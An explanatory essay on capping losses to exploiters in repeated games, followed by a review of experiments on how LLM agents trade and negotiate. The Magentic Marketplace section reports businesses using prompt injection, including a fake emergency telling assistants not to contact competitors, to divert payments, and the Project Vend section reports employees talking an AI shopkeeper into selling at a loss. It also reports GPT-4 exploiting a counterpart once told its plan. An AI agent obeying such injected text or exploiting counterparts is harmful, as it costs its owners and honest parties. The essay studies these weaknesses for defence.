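Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies an agent that must decide whether to trust someone who may be a friend or an enemy and who can show reliability only through actions. In one version of the model, this other party gives the agent information, the stakes in each round are random, and a friend always tells the truth. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting small in project choice*, describe a second version, in which one player chooses the size of a loan and the other either invests the money or defaults. In equilibrium, the loans gradually grow.

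An enemy gains by acting like a friend until a large enough opportunity arrives. Because friends never lie, a single lie exposes it, so it can exploit its credibility only once. The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Let s be the current stake and W be what the exploiter expects to gain from later rounds if the agent still trusts it. Betrayal earns 4s now and nothing afterwards, while cooperation earns 2s + W, so betrayal earns more when s is above W/2. If W is 20, the exploiter cooperates at every stake below 10 and betrays the agent at the first stake above 10, so the agent can't predict from a hundred honest deals at a stake of 5 how this counterpart will behave at a stake of 50.

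The enemy still has to provide something useful while it waits. Sobel uses this to explain why long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts.

### A stake rule that caps the net loss

An agent can raise its stakes and still cap its net loss by staking only its initial allowance and its winnings. Suppose it starts with an allowance of 1 and stakes its whole balance each round. A cooperative round earns 2 per unit staked, which triples the balance, while a betrayal loses 1 per unit, which reduces it to zero. The table shows gains and losses relative to mutual defection.

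| Round | Stake | Agent's gain before the round | Agent's total after a betrayal | Exploiter's total after betraying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 14 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | −1 | 44 |
| 4 | 27 | 26 | −1 | 134 |

The agent's net loss never exceeds 1 point, however long the exploiter waits. But if the exploiter betrays it in round 3, the agent still loses 9 points at once and the exploiter gains 36. If the agent has already used the points it won earlier, it must cover the loss from another source.

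The rule also rewards waiting. In any round, the exploiter can take 4s by betraying the agent, or it can wait, taking 2s now and 12s in the next round. Waiting is better if the chance of another round is above 1 in 6. With constant stakes, that chance would have to be above 1 in 2.

Staking everything also means that one accidental defection wipes out the account. If a well-meaning partner defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, the agent has only a 37% chance of reaching round 101 with anything left to stake. Staking half the account is more robust because one mistake undoes only one round of growth: a cooperative round doubles the account and a defection halves it.

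The agent must also cap the stake to limit the damage from a single betrayal. With a ceiling of 3, the agent can lose at most 3 points per betrayal, and the exploiter can gain at most 12. But the cap also limits each player's gain from a loyal partnership to 6 points a round above mutual defection.

### Raising stakes slowly enough to expose an exploiter

Rising stakes can also sort partners, but only if the stakes rise slowly. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) studies two partners who jointly set their stakes and individually decide whether to cooperate or betray. Neither knows the other's type. A "low" type prefers to betray, which benefits it, hurts its partner and ends the game (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020, *Starting small to communicate*). A "high" type prefers to cooperate as long as its partner does. Watson shows that two high types can sustain cooperation by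 starting small, however likely they initially thought betrayal was.

Hua and Watson study a simpler case in which only one side's type is unknown. In each round, the agent sets a stake s between 0 and 1. The counterpart gets s if it cooperates and x times s if it betrays, which ends the game. A higher x makes betrayal more tempting. Suppose the counterpart values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Cooperating forever at a constant stake is then worth 10s, so a counterpart with x above 10 must betray at some point.

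Whether an exploiter betrays early depends on how fast the stakes rise. At stake s, betraying now earns xs, while waiting one round earns s plus 0.9x times the next stake. A counterpart with x = 20 therefore waits if the next stake is more than 5.6% higher. If the agent raises the stake more slowly than that, this counterpart betrays in the first round, but going from 0.01 to 1 takes about 85 rounds. For x = 12, the limit is 1.9% and the increase takes about 250 rounds. No exploiter betrays early if the stake grows by more than 11% a round, which includes tripling it.

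The agent also has to resist raising the stake too quickly. Once the first round passes without a betrayal, the agent has reason to think its counterpart is reliable, so it will want to raise the stake to 1 immediately. An exploiter that expects this won't betray in the first round. Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, finds that the types separate quickly in the best equilibria when partners can commit to a schedule. His 1999 paper looks for a schedule that the partners would not want to renegotiate, and under that schedule the types separate more slowly. Hua and Watson let the agent revise its plan at any time. As the periods in their model become shorter, the possible outcomes converge on a single path, in which the stake starts small and gradually rises to the maximum.

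These results show that cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but they don't show that the agent's loss stays below a fixed number. A counterpart's type also depends on its incentives rather than its intentions. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, the payoff from betrayal is only twice the payoff from one round of cooperation. A counterpart that expects more than two further rounds would therefore count as a good type at constant stakes, even if it planned to defect as soon as it learned that the relationship was ending.

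Experiments suggest that people understand the value of starting small. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson had participants play the prisoner's dilemma twice and compared fixed stakes with stakes the players chose. Players found the most profitable pattern, which was to make the second stake larger than the first, but not too much larger. This pattern helped them more when they chose it than when the researchers imposed it. But the experiment had only two rounds, so it could not test an exploiter that builds a long record.

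Sometimes the agent benefits from letting an exploiter wait. Atakan and colleagues study an adviser who knows whether the right decision is 0 or 1, and a decision-maker who may secretly want to shift every decision by the same amount. Once the decision-maker acts on this bias, it gets no more honest advice. If the possible bias is large enough and likely enough, then in the best equilibrium for both players, the stakes rise just fast enough to make a biased decision-maker indifferent between acting on the bias now and waiting.

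Their condition implies that each stake is 4b² times the previous one. With b = 1 and three rounds, the stakes are 1/21, 4/21 and 16/21 of the total. The adviser does not want to expose the bias early, because a biased decision-maker makes good decisions while it hides. But if it is still hiding in the last round, it acts on its bias when 76% of the total is at stake. When b is below 1/2, the adviser does better with shrinking stakes.

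Slow growth therefore suits an agent that wants to identify exploiters while losing little, and faster growth suits one that mainly wants them to behave well for as long as possible. Both work only if the exploiter loses something by being exposed, which may not happen if it can start again under another name.

### How caps multiply

An agent that tries to cap its loss at 1 point per counterpart actually caps it per name. An exploiter that uses 1,000 names can take 1,000 points from the agent and earn 4,000 for itself. In the agent's records, the exploiter appears as 1,000 strangers who each defected once, and every loss is within the limit.

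Copies of the agent multiply the cap in the same way. If 10,000 copies keep separate accounts and each meets the same exploiter once, they can lose 10,000 points in total, even if the exploiter uses only one name. If it uses 1,000 names against each copy, the combined cap is 10 million points.

Lowering the opening stake greatly reduces the loss to exploiters who return under new names. If the agent starts each account at 0.001 instead of 1 and still triples its stake after every cooperative round, its net loss to 1,000 names is at most 1 point. An honest newcomer needs only seven cooperative rounds to bring the stake above 1. But the total loss still grows with the number of names and copies, and some stakes, such as lending a key, can't be divided into smaller ones.

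### What cheap names cost honest newcomers

Other defences put anyone who starts again at a disadvantage. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray in which people can leave a partner at any time and find another who knows nothing about their past. New partners cooperate less in the first period, which punishes anyone who cheats and moves on.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) calculates the minimum loss from such a defence. In its model, a large population plays the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players. Everyone can see what each name has done, but players can change names freely.

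If names were permanent, players could sustain almost full cooperation by defecting only against those who broke the rules in the previous round. When players can change names freely, a player can defect and come back as a newcomer. The players could threaten to defect forever after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A more robust solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". A newcomer cooperates with established players, who sometimes defect against it at first but cooperate fully after that. Suppose 10% of players leave each round. If the population is large and mistakes are very rare, established players must defect against newcomers about 58% of the time, so a newcomer loses about 1.05 points on average in its first round. The expected loss from starting again then just cancels the 1 point that a player gains by defecting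 against a cooperator.

Newcomers later recover about half of this loss by collecting dues from others. The rest is a net loss to the population of 0.53 points per player. An average stay of ten rounds could have earned each player 10 points, so about 5% of the possible gains are lost. With 25% turnover, this rises to about 14%.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when the population is large and mistakes sometimes happen, no equilibrium can do substantially better than one in which players distrust newcomers. Established players must earn enough more than newcomers to make their names worth keeping. The least wasteful way to create this gap is to transfer value from newcomers to established players. Starting everyone at low stakes is less efficient, because the newcomer's loss benefits nobody. As long as new names are free, distrust therefore causes a loss that no cleverer rule can avoid, and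 most of that loss falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

In practice, a newcomer's dues can mean taking the risk in a trade, which lets the established party learn about the newcomer without risking a loss. When strangers traded cards for the game *Magic* online, the person without a reputation had to send a card first. New eBay buyers might have to wait for their cheques to clear before the seller shipped the goods.

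An agent playing the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 can do the same by defecting in the first round and then cooperating only with newcomers who cooperated. An exploiter that cooperates first and then defects loses 1 point relative to mutual defection and then gains 4, an average gain of 1.5 a round. If it kept its name and continued to cooperate, it would gain 2 in each later round. If the agent cooperated with newcomers immediately, the exploiter could gain 4 every round by changing its name each time. The agent is also protected, because it gains more from the newcomer's first cooperation than it loses from the betrayal. But an honest newcomer earns 0 instead of 3 in its first round. It must also know the custom, since plain tit-for-tat would respond to the agent's first defection by starting a cycle of retaliation.

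### Shared records, deposits and pooled allowances

Copies of an agent that share a record of each counterpart can stop an exploiter from using the same name to exploit them all. If 50 copies meet an exploiter before the first report reaches the others, they lose 50 points instead of 10,000. The record doesn't identify an exploiter who returns under a new name, so the agent still needs to require dues or some other sacrifice from newcomers.

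Friedman and Resnick assume that the record is accurate and treat unreliable reports as a separate problem. They mention that eBay users seemed reluctant to leave negative feedback for fear of getting it in return. One buyer received a cheque for more than the price of his purchase, along with a request not to post a negative comment. An exploiter with many names can also use them to praise itself or accuse an honest rival. Even an accurate record can mislead if it counts deals without showing how much was at stake, because an exploiter can earn a good record in small deals and then use it to cheat in a large one.

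Records work much better if each participant can have only one lasting name. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which an intermediary issues once to each person in a given setting. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets the intermediary certify the name without seeing it, so the holder can stay anonymous. Players then distrust anyone without such a name, and almost full cooperation becomes possible without charging newcomers. However, the intermediary must verify each applicant's identity, and an exploiter that can obtain other people's identities can still return.

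A deposit can deter betrayal even when the counterpart has no long record. In the prisoner's dilemma, betraying a cooperative agent earns the exploiter 2s more in that round than cooperating would, where s is the stake. At a stake of 9, losing a deposit above 18 outweighs this gain. If the agent receives the deposit, it more than covers the agent's loss of 9. But someone has to decide whether a betrayal took place. An agent that receives the deposit has a reason to make false accusations, and an honest counterpart can lose its deposit through one mistake.

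An entry fee needs no judge, but Friedman and Resnick show that it can exclude people. In their example, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a given sum matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a wealthy one. A fee large enough to stop wealthy players from defecting and rejoining would be worth about 111 points to a poor player. The game is worth at most 10 points to that player, so they stay out. A large deposit also excludes people who can't raise the money, even if they would get it back.

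A pooled allowance requires nothing from the counterpart. Suppose 10,000 copies share an allowance of 100 points, and each copy must reserve a point before it cooperates with a stranger. Their combined net loss to strangers can't exceed 100 points, however many names an exploiter uses. If copies instead recorded losses only afterwards, all 10,000 could see the full allowance and lose a point each at the same time.

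One exploiter can use up the whole pool. With 100 names, it can take all 100 points, earn 400, and leave every copy unable to cooperate first with anyone new. The agent could have earned 2,000 points over 1,000 rounds with each honest newcomer it then refuses. It could refill the pool from its gains elsewhere, but the exploiter could keep taking the new points.

The agent can limit this damage by keeping a separate account for its gains from each established partner. These relationships can then continue when the pool is empty. Newcomers lose access unless they cooperate first, in which case their dues supply the allowance that the pool no longer can.

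## Do deployed AI agents meet the conditions of these guarantees?

Most AI agents that buy, sell or negotiate run on a *large language model*, a program that learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. Other software lets the model search catalogues, send messages and make payments. The earlier guarantees protect such an agent only if its task resembles the games in the proofs and the agent follows the rule exactly.

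| Condition | In repeated-game experiments | When agents trade or share work |
|---|---|---|
| Known payoffs | The prompt usually states them | The agent knows the price but may never learn the quality |
| Visible actions | Each player sees every move | The agent sees offers and messages, but not whether they are true |
| Repeated meetings with the same party | Usually 10 to 30 rounds | Often a single deal |
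| A safe fallback the agent can compute | Defect | Decline the deal, if the agent can afford to wait |
| Bounded harm per round | The payoff table sets it | The price limits the cash at risk, but not the harm from leaked data |
| The agent plays the prescribed strategy | Uncertain | Uncertain unless other software enforces it |

Suppose an agent can buy translations from a stranger for $20 each, and a good one is worth $35 to the agent's owner. A good translation gains the agent $15, a worthless one loses it $20, and declining earns 0, so the security value is 0. Over ten possible purchases, Safe Policy Selection caps the expected loss at about $59 and Hedge at about $65. An agent that never returns to a seller after one bad translation can lose at most $20 to that seller.

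An agent that may risk only the gifts it has received would never buy anything, because declining earns 0 whatever the seller does and so leaves the agent with nothing to risk. The seller would have to offer a free sample first. One free translation worth $35, for example, would let the agent risk a $20 purchase.

All these caps depend on the agent's ability to tell a good translation from a bad one. If a seller delivers fluent nonsense and the agent accepts it, the agent records a gain of $15 each time. After ten purchases its account shows a gain of $150, although its owner has lost $200, and the agent then risks more because of the recorded gain.

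Declining may not be safe either. If the agent's owner will lose a $500 client unless someone translates a contract by Friday, the security value depends on whether another translator is available, and the agent may not know this.

### Regret in language models

Language models might limit their losses without being given a formal rule. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the external regret of OpenAI's GPT-4 and several other models from the same period. In each round, the model received every action's past losses and chose probabilities for its next move. When the losses were random or followed a trend, the model's regret usually grew more slowly than the number of rounds. In repeated games, its regret was often lower than that of standard algorithms.

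The trend was weaker in longer tests. Over 500 rounds of random costs, the regret of GPT-4o, a later version, grew roughly as n^0.85, while the regret of two standard algorithms grew as n^0.52 to n^0.68. At n^0.85, playing ten times as many rounds reduces the average regret per round by only 29%.

Park and colleagues also tried an adaptive opponent. After GPT-4 chose its probabilities, the opponent assigned a loss of 10 to the more likely of its two actions and 0 to the other. A model that always committed fully to one action would lose 10 a round, while the better fixed action would lose at most 5 a round on average. Hedge would keep its regret low by staying close to even odds. For GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4 Turbo, the researchers could not rule out regret that grows in proportion to n. The same was true when the lower-loss action simply alternated, with some random noise, so the failure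 did not require an opponent that reacted to the model.

The form of the agent's record also mattered. In a test where the losses alternated for a while and then settled, GPT-4 did better than the standard algorithms when it saw every past round. It did much worse when it saw only the running totals. Agents with long histories often have to work from summaries, and Park and colleagues used summaries in their 500-round tests to shorten the prompts.

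They also designed a training method that rewards low regret directly. Small models trained this way kept their regret low in both cases where GPT-4 had failed. GPT-4's results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show why good average performance is weak evidence of how a model will do against an exploiter. GPT-4 usually did well when losses were random or followed a trend, but it failed when they were chosen to hurt it.

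### Older models facing a defector

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had five models play ten-round games. Their prisoner's dilemma paid 8 points each for mutual cooperation, 5 each for mutual defection, and 10 to a lone defector, whose partner got 0. An agent could therefore guarantee itself 50 points over ten rounds by defecting every round. The table shows how the models did against a player that always defected.

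| Model | Rounds in which it cooperated | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 45 |
| Claude 2 | 2 | 40 |
| text-davinci-003 | 6 | 20 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 10 | 0 |

GPT-4 lost exactly what tit-for-tat would have lost, while two of the models never stopped cooperating. But when a counterpart defected once and then cooperated for nine rounds, GPT-4 defected in all nine, scoring 90 to the counterpart's 10. If GPT-4 had returned to cooperation, it would have scored 72 and the counterpart 82.

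GPT-4 started cooperating again after Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. When they instead told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 used this information to exploit that player, defecting in every round.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. In most of them, two language models competed against ten classic programs such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger. In the last tournament, three language models played each other, a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy, and a random player. The models received the payoffs, the match history and the chance that the match would end after each round.

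The first two columns of figures below show how often each model cooperated after the opponent exploited it (a) and after both defected (d). An agent that cooperated at these rates against a constant defector would, in the long run, cooperate in a fraction d/(1 − a + d) of the rounds. The last column gives each model's projected loss over 1,000 rounds based on this formula, assuming it cooperates in the first round.

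| Model | Mostly faced | After being exploited | After mutual defection | Projected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Classic programs | 3.4% | 8.3% | 80 |
| GPT-4o mini | Classic programs | 15.5% | 8.9% | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Language models | 9.1% | 15.1% | 143 |
| GPT-4o mini | Language models | 47.3% | 16.3% | 237 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Language models | 62.6% | 39.7% | 516 |

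Tit-for-tat would lose 1 point and win-stay lose-shift would lose 500. This projection is only a rough guide to the models' behavior, because none of the tournaments included a constant defector and most matches lasted about ten rounds or less. A model might well stop cooperating after its opponent defected 50 times in a row, but nothing in its design guarantees that it would.

The same models forgave far more often when their opponents were mostly other language models. This helped them cooperate, but an exploiter could benefit by behaving like one of those opponents.

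GPT-4o mini also failed to adjust when future rounds became unlikely. In one tournament, each match had a 75% chance of ending after every round. Under that rule, constant cooperation against tit-for-tat earns 4 points on average, and constant defection earns 5.33. Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and GPT-4o mini in 95.7%, and GPT-4o mini was eliminated by the third of five phases. Its explanations sometimes mentioned the 75% chance but still gave building trust as the reason to cooperate. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each version of the tournament only once, so the differences in the models' behaviour are more reliable than the final standings.

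### Newer models

Models still differed in 2026. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models, 38 games and 51,906 trials. In its ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 71.5% of its moves, including after a betrayal, and GPT-5 Nano in 1.5%. Gemini 3 Pro, at 56.8%, typically cooperated until round 9 and defected in round 10.

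Each of these patterns has a drawback. An agent that almost always defects is well protected but misses most of what it could gain with a tit-for-tat player. An agent that cooperates after a betrayal can repair a mistake, but how much it loses to a persistent defector depends on when it stops cooperating. A counterpart like Gemini 3 Pro looks reliable until the last round, just as an exploiter would if it were waiting for high stakes.

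*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports simulations in which more successful agents spread through a population. The strongest predictor of the outcome, among the factors the study considered, was which company made the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced aggressive populations in up to 77% of the runs with a biased mix of agents, while GPT-5.4 Mini produced cooperative populations in 70% of runs under one style of prompting. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash had cooperated in 85% of its moves in one of Payne and Alloui-Cros's long-horizon tournaments. An owner therefore can't infer a model's behaviour in one setting from its score in another.

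### Does the behaviour survive rewording?

Akata and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's refusal to forgive depended on the prompt. They renamed and reordered the options, replaced points with dollars or coins, added cover stories and lengthened the game. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. But according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari found in 2023 that GPT-3.5 reacted strongly to context, such as whether the prompt described the other player as a casual friend or a diplomatic partner.

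The question is still open for newer models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the instructions, the agent's personality description and how its memory presents earlier rounds, using GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2. It charts statistically significant differences in payoffs and cooperation between versions of the instructions. The bounds in the earlier sections don't depend on how the game is described, so an agent whose play changes with the wording is not reliably following any of the strategies that guarantee them.

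*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a suitable test for exploitation, in which the same four models play ten-round games against tit-for-tat, a random player, a constant cooperator and a constant defector, with 30 runs per condition. But an agent that behaved safely in all 30 runs could still have a true failure rate as high as 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. An exploiter can also search for wording that makes the agent fail, which random testing may never include.

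A model that understands a strategy may still not follow it. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a coordination game in which the two players preferred different options and did best by taking turns. GPT-4 could predict that its partner would alternate, but it kept choosing its own preferred option. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move before choosing its own. None of the researchers behind these experiments asked a model to follow a bounded-loss strategy, so the results show what the models do by default, not how well a model would keep an account of gifts or stick to a forgiveness limit.

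### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Assistant agents looked for a restaurant or contractor on behalf of invented customers, and other agents answered for the businesses. An assistant could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

If a purchase included everything requested, the customer valued it at twice the average price and gained that amount minus the price paid. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing, so the customer lost the full price. Declining to buy was safe, and a single order could lose no more than its price, but an agent that kept buying could have lost more. One small model, Qwen3-14b, sometimes made excessive purchases without comparing them, and sometimes criticised its own wrong action while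 carrying it out.

Some businesses tried to manipulate the assistants by claiming false awards, inventing satisfied customers, or warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used *prompt injection*, in which ordinary content hides text written to look like an instruction to the model. One such business claimed there was an emergency and instructed assistants not to contact its competitors.

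Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them too, although strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two small open models did badly, and prompt injection often diverted all their payments to the manipulator. GPT-4o was a leading commercial model not long before this test, so better models seem to have solved part of the problem. But Bansal and colleagues fixed the manipulative texts in advance, while a real exploiter could keep revising them until one worked.

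Sellers could also gain an advantage without lying, by being the first to make an offer. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, so a fast seller could beat a slower one with a better offer. In one market, the least biased model, GPT-4.1, still chose the first offer in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. In some tests, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time.

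When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted one of their early offers. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the researchers gave them only the three best matches.

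The experiment can't show whether an agent would learn to avoid a dishonest seller, because neither the agents nor the market had to learn from past deals. Bansal and colleagues name repeated interaction as a natural next step. Most of the guarantees also depend on it, since a cap on losses to a known seller does little to protect a customer who buys only once.

### A real shop and a real market

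Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a test with real customers, in which a modified version of the company's Claude model, called Claudius, ran a small shop in its San Francisco office. Employees talked Claudius into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but blamed some of the failures on how it had set up the model.

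Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the limits in the agent's instructions. The agent would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0, and it was not to place orders far larger than it could store, which was about 10 products per slot in the vending machine and about 30 of each product in the inventory.

A zero-balance rule caps the total cash the shop can lose if the payment system enforces it and nobody adds money to the account. But it does not detect a sale below cost. Suppose the agent buys a cube for $80 and a customer talks it into selling for $50. The sale raises the balance by $50, so monitoring the balance alone would not reveal the $30 loss. The shop needs a different rule for this, such as a minimum price that covers what it paid for each item.

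In the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 and opened shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that newer models and tools made the business profitable but that people could still manipulate it. The improvement came from changes made between the phases, not from the agent learning to recognise an exploiter while dealing with one. The customers were also colleagues testing an experiment, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would try to exploit a shop.

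*Project Deal* describes how Anthropic let AI agents trade with each other for its employees in 2026. Claude first interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy or sell, their asking prices and the negotiating style they preferred. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in four parallel markets. Two markets used only Opus, and two mixed it with Haiku, a smaller and weaker model. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

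VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that the 69 participants made deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 per deal. Opus sellers earned $2.68 more per item on average, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, both more than a tenth of the average deal's value. The people with weaker agents did not clearly notice the disadvantage.

These differences show how an agent can repeatedly get a poor share of the gains without ever accepting a deal worse than no deal, though they do not establish that anyone cheated. The security value is a weak baseline for this kind of loss, as it was against an extortioner. If the owner can't see the disadvantage, the agent can't rely on the owner to correct it.

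These three trials are evidence about where agents are vulnerable, but they do not test whether the guarantees would have helped, because none used a formal bounded-loss strategy.

### Costs that the cap does not count

A negotiating agent often knows things its counterpart would like to know. Suppose an owner lists a bicycle for $50 and tells the agent she would accept $30. A buyer is willing to pay $45. If the agent reveals the $30 figure, the buyer offers $30 and the agent accepts. The owner is no worse off than if she had kept the bicycle, so she has no loss relative to the security value, although she could have received $15 more.

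The buyer may also pass the figure on to others. A seller with five bicycles could then lose $75 across five buyers, even though none of them broke a promise or took more than $15. If the leaked information is something like a password or medical record, it may be impossible to put a price on the harm, and refusing to deal with the buyer again won't undo it.

A deal that suits both parties can still harm other people. When a restaurant in the simulated market falsely accused its rivals of causing food poisoning, an agent that believed it might still have bought exactly the meal its customer wanted. The customer would have lost nothing, but an honest restaurant would have lost a sale. A measure of loss based only on the agent's own payoffs excludes this harm, as does every form of regret in the earlier sections.

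Caution also harms honest counterparts. The agent that caps its loss at $20 by dropping a translator after one bad delivery does so whether the cause was a mistake or fraud. An honest translator who makes a serious mistake in 5% of jobs will lose this customer after 20 jobs on average. The agent then gives up an expected $13.25 on each further job, and the translator loses whatever profit it would have made.

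### What spending limits and approval already provide

Some of the protection needs no learning. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that each participant in Project Deal had a budget of $100. If the payment system enforces that budget, a buyer can't lose more than $100 in cash, whatever the agent believes about its counterparts. This limit is stronger than most of the guarantees in the earlier sections because it covers realised as well as expected loss, and it holds even if the model fails to follow a strategy correctly. But it doesn't prevent losses from selling goods too cheaply.

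A budget is a crude loss allowance because it counts good purchases as well as bad ones. With $100, the translation-buying agent can make five purchases, and then it must stop even if all five were excellent. The owner could restore $20 to the budget after checking that a translation is good. Five worthless translations would still exhaust the allowance, but the agent could keep buying good ones for as long as the owner could pay. Someone other than the seller has to do the check, because a dishonest seller would approve its own fluent nonsense.

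Requiring human approval above a certain price works like a per-round loss limit. If the threshold is $50, an exploiter can charge $49 for something worthless, and 20 such purchases cost $980. A separate limit on total unapproved spending caps these losses. With a $200 limit, the exploiter could make four such sales before the agent needed approval.

How much approval helps depends on what the approver knows. A person who sees only the agent's summary may approve a restaurant because of an award the restaurant invented. The approver needs to see the original offer and have some independent way to check it. Such checks take time, so people will usually reserve them for larger deals.

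Bansal and colleagues recommend that people keep control of critical actions and give agents more freedom as they prove trustworthy. But an agent may have a clean record because nobody has yet tried hard to exploit it, and a higher spending limit gives exploiters more reason to try.

Withholding information from an agent limits what it can reveal, just as a spending limit caps what it can spend. An agent that knows only the $50 asking price for the bicycle can't reveal that its owner would accept $30. But it may also refuse a $40 offer, which would have gained the owner $10. She can avoid some of these refusals by having the agent forward any offer below $50 to her, which still keeps her $30 minimum out of the conversation with the buyer.
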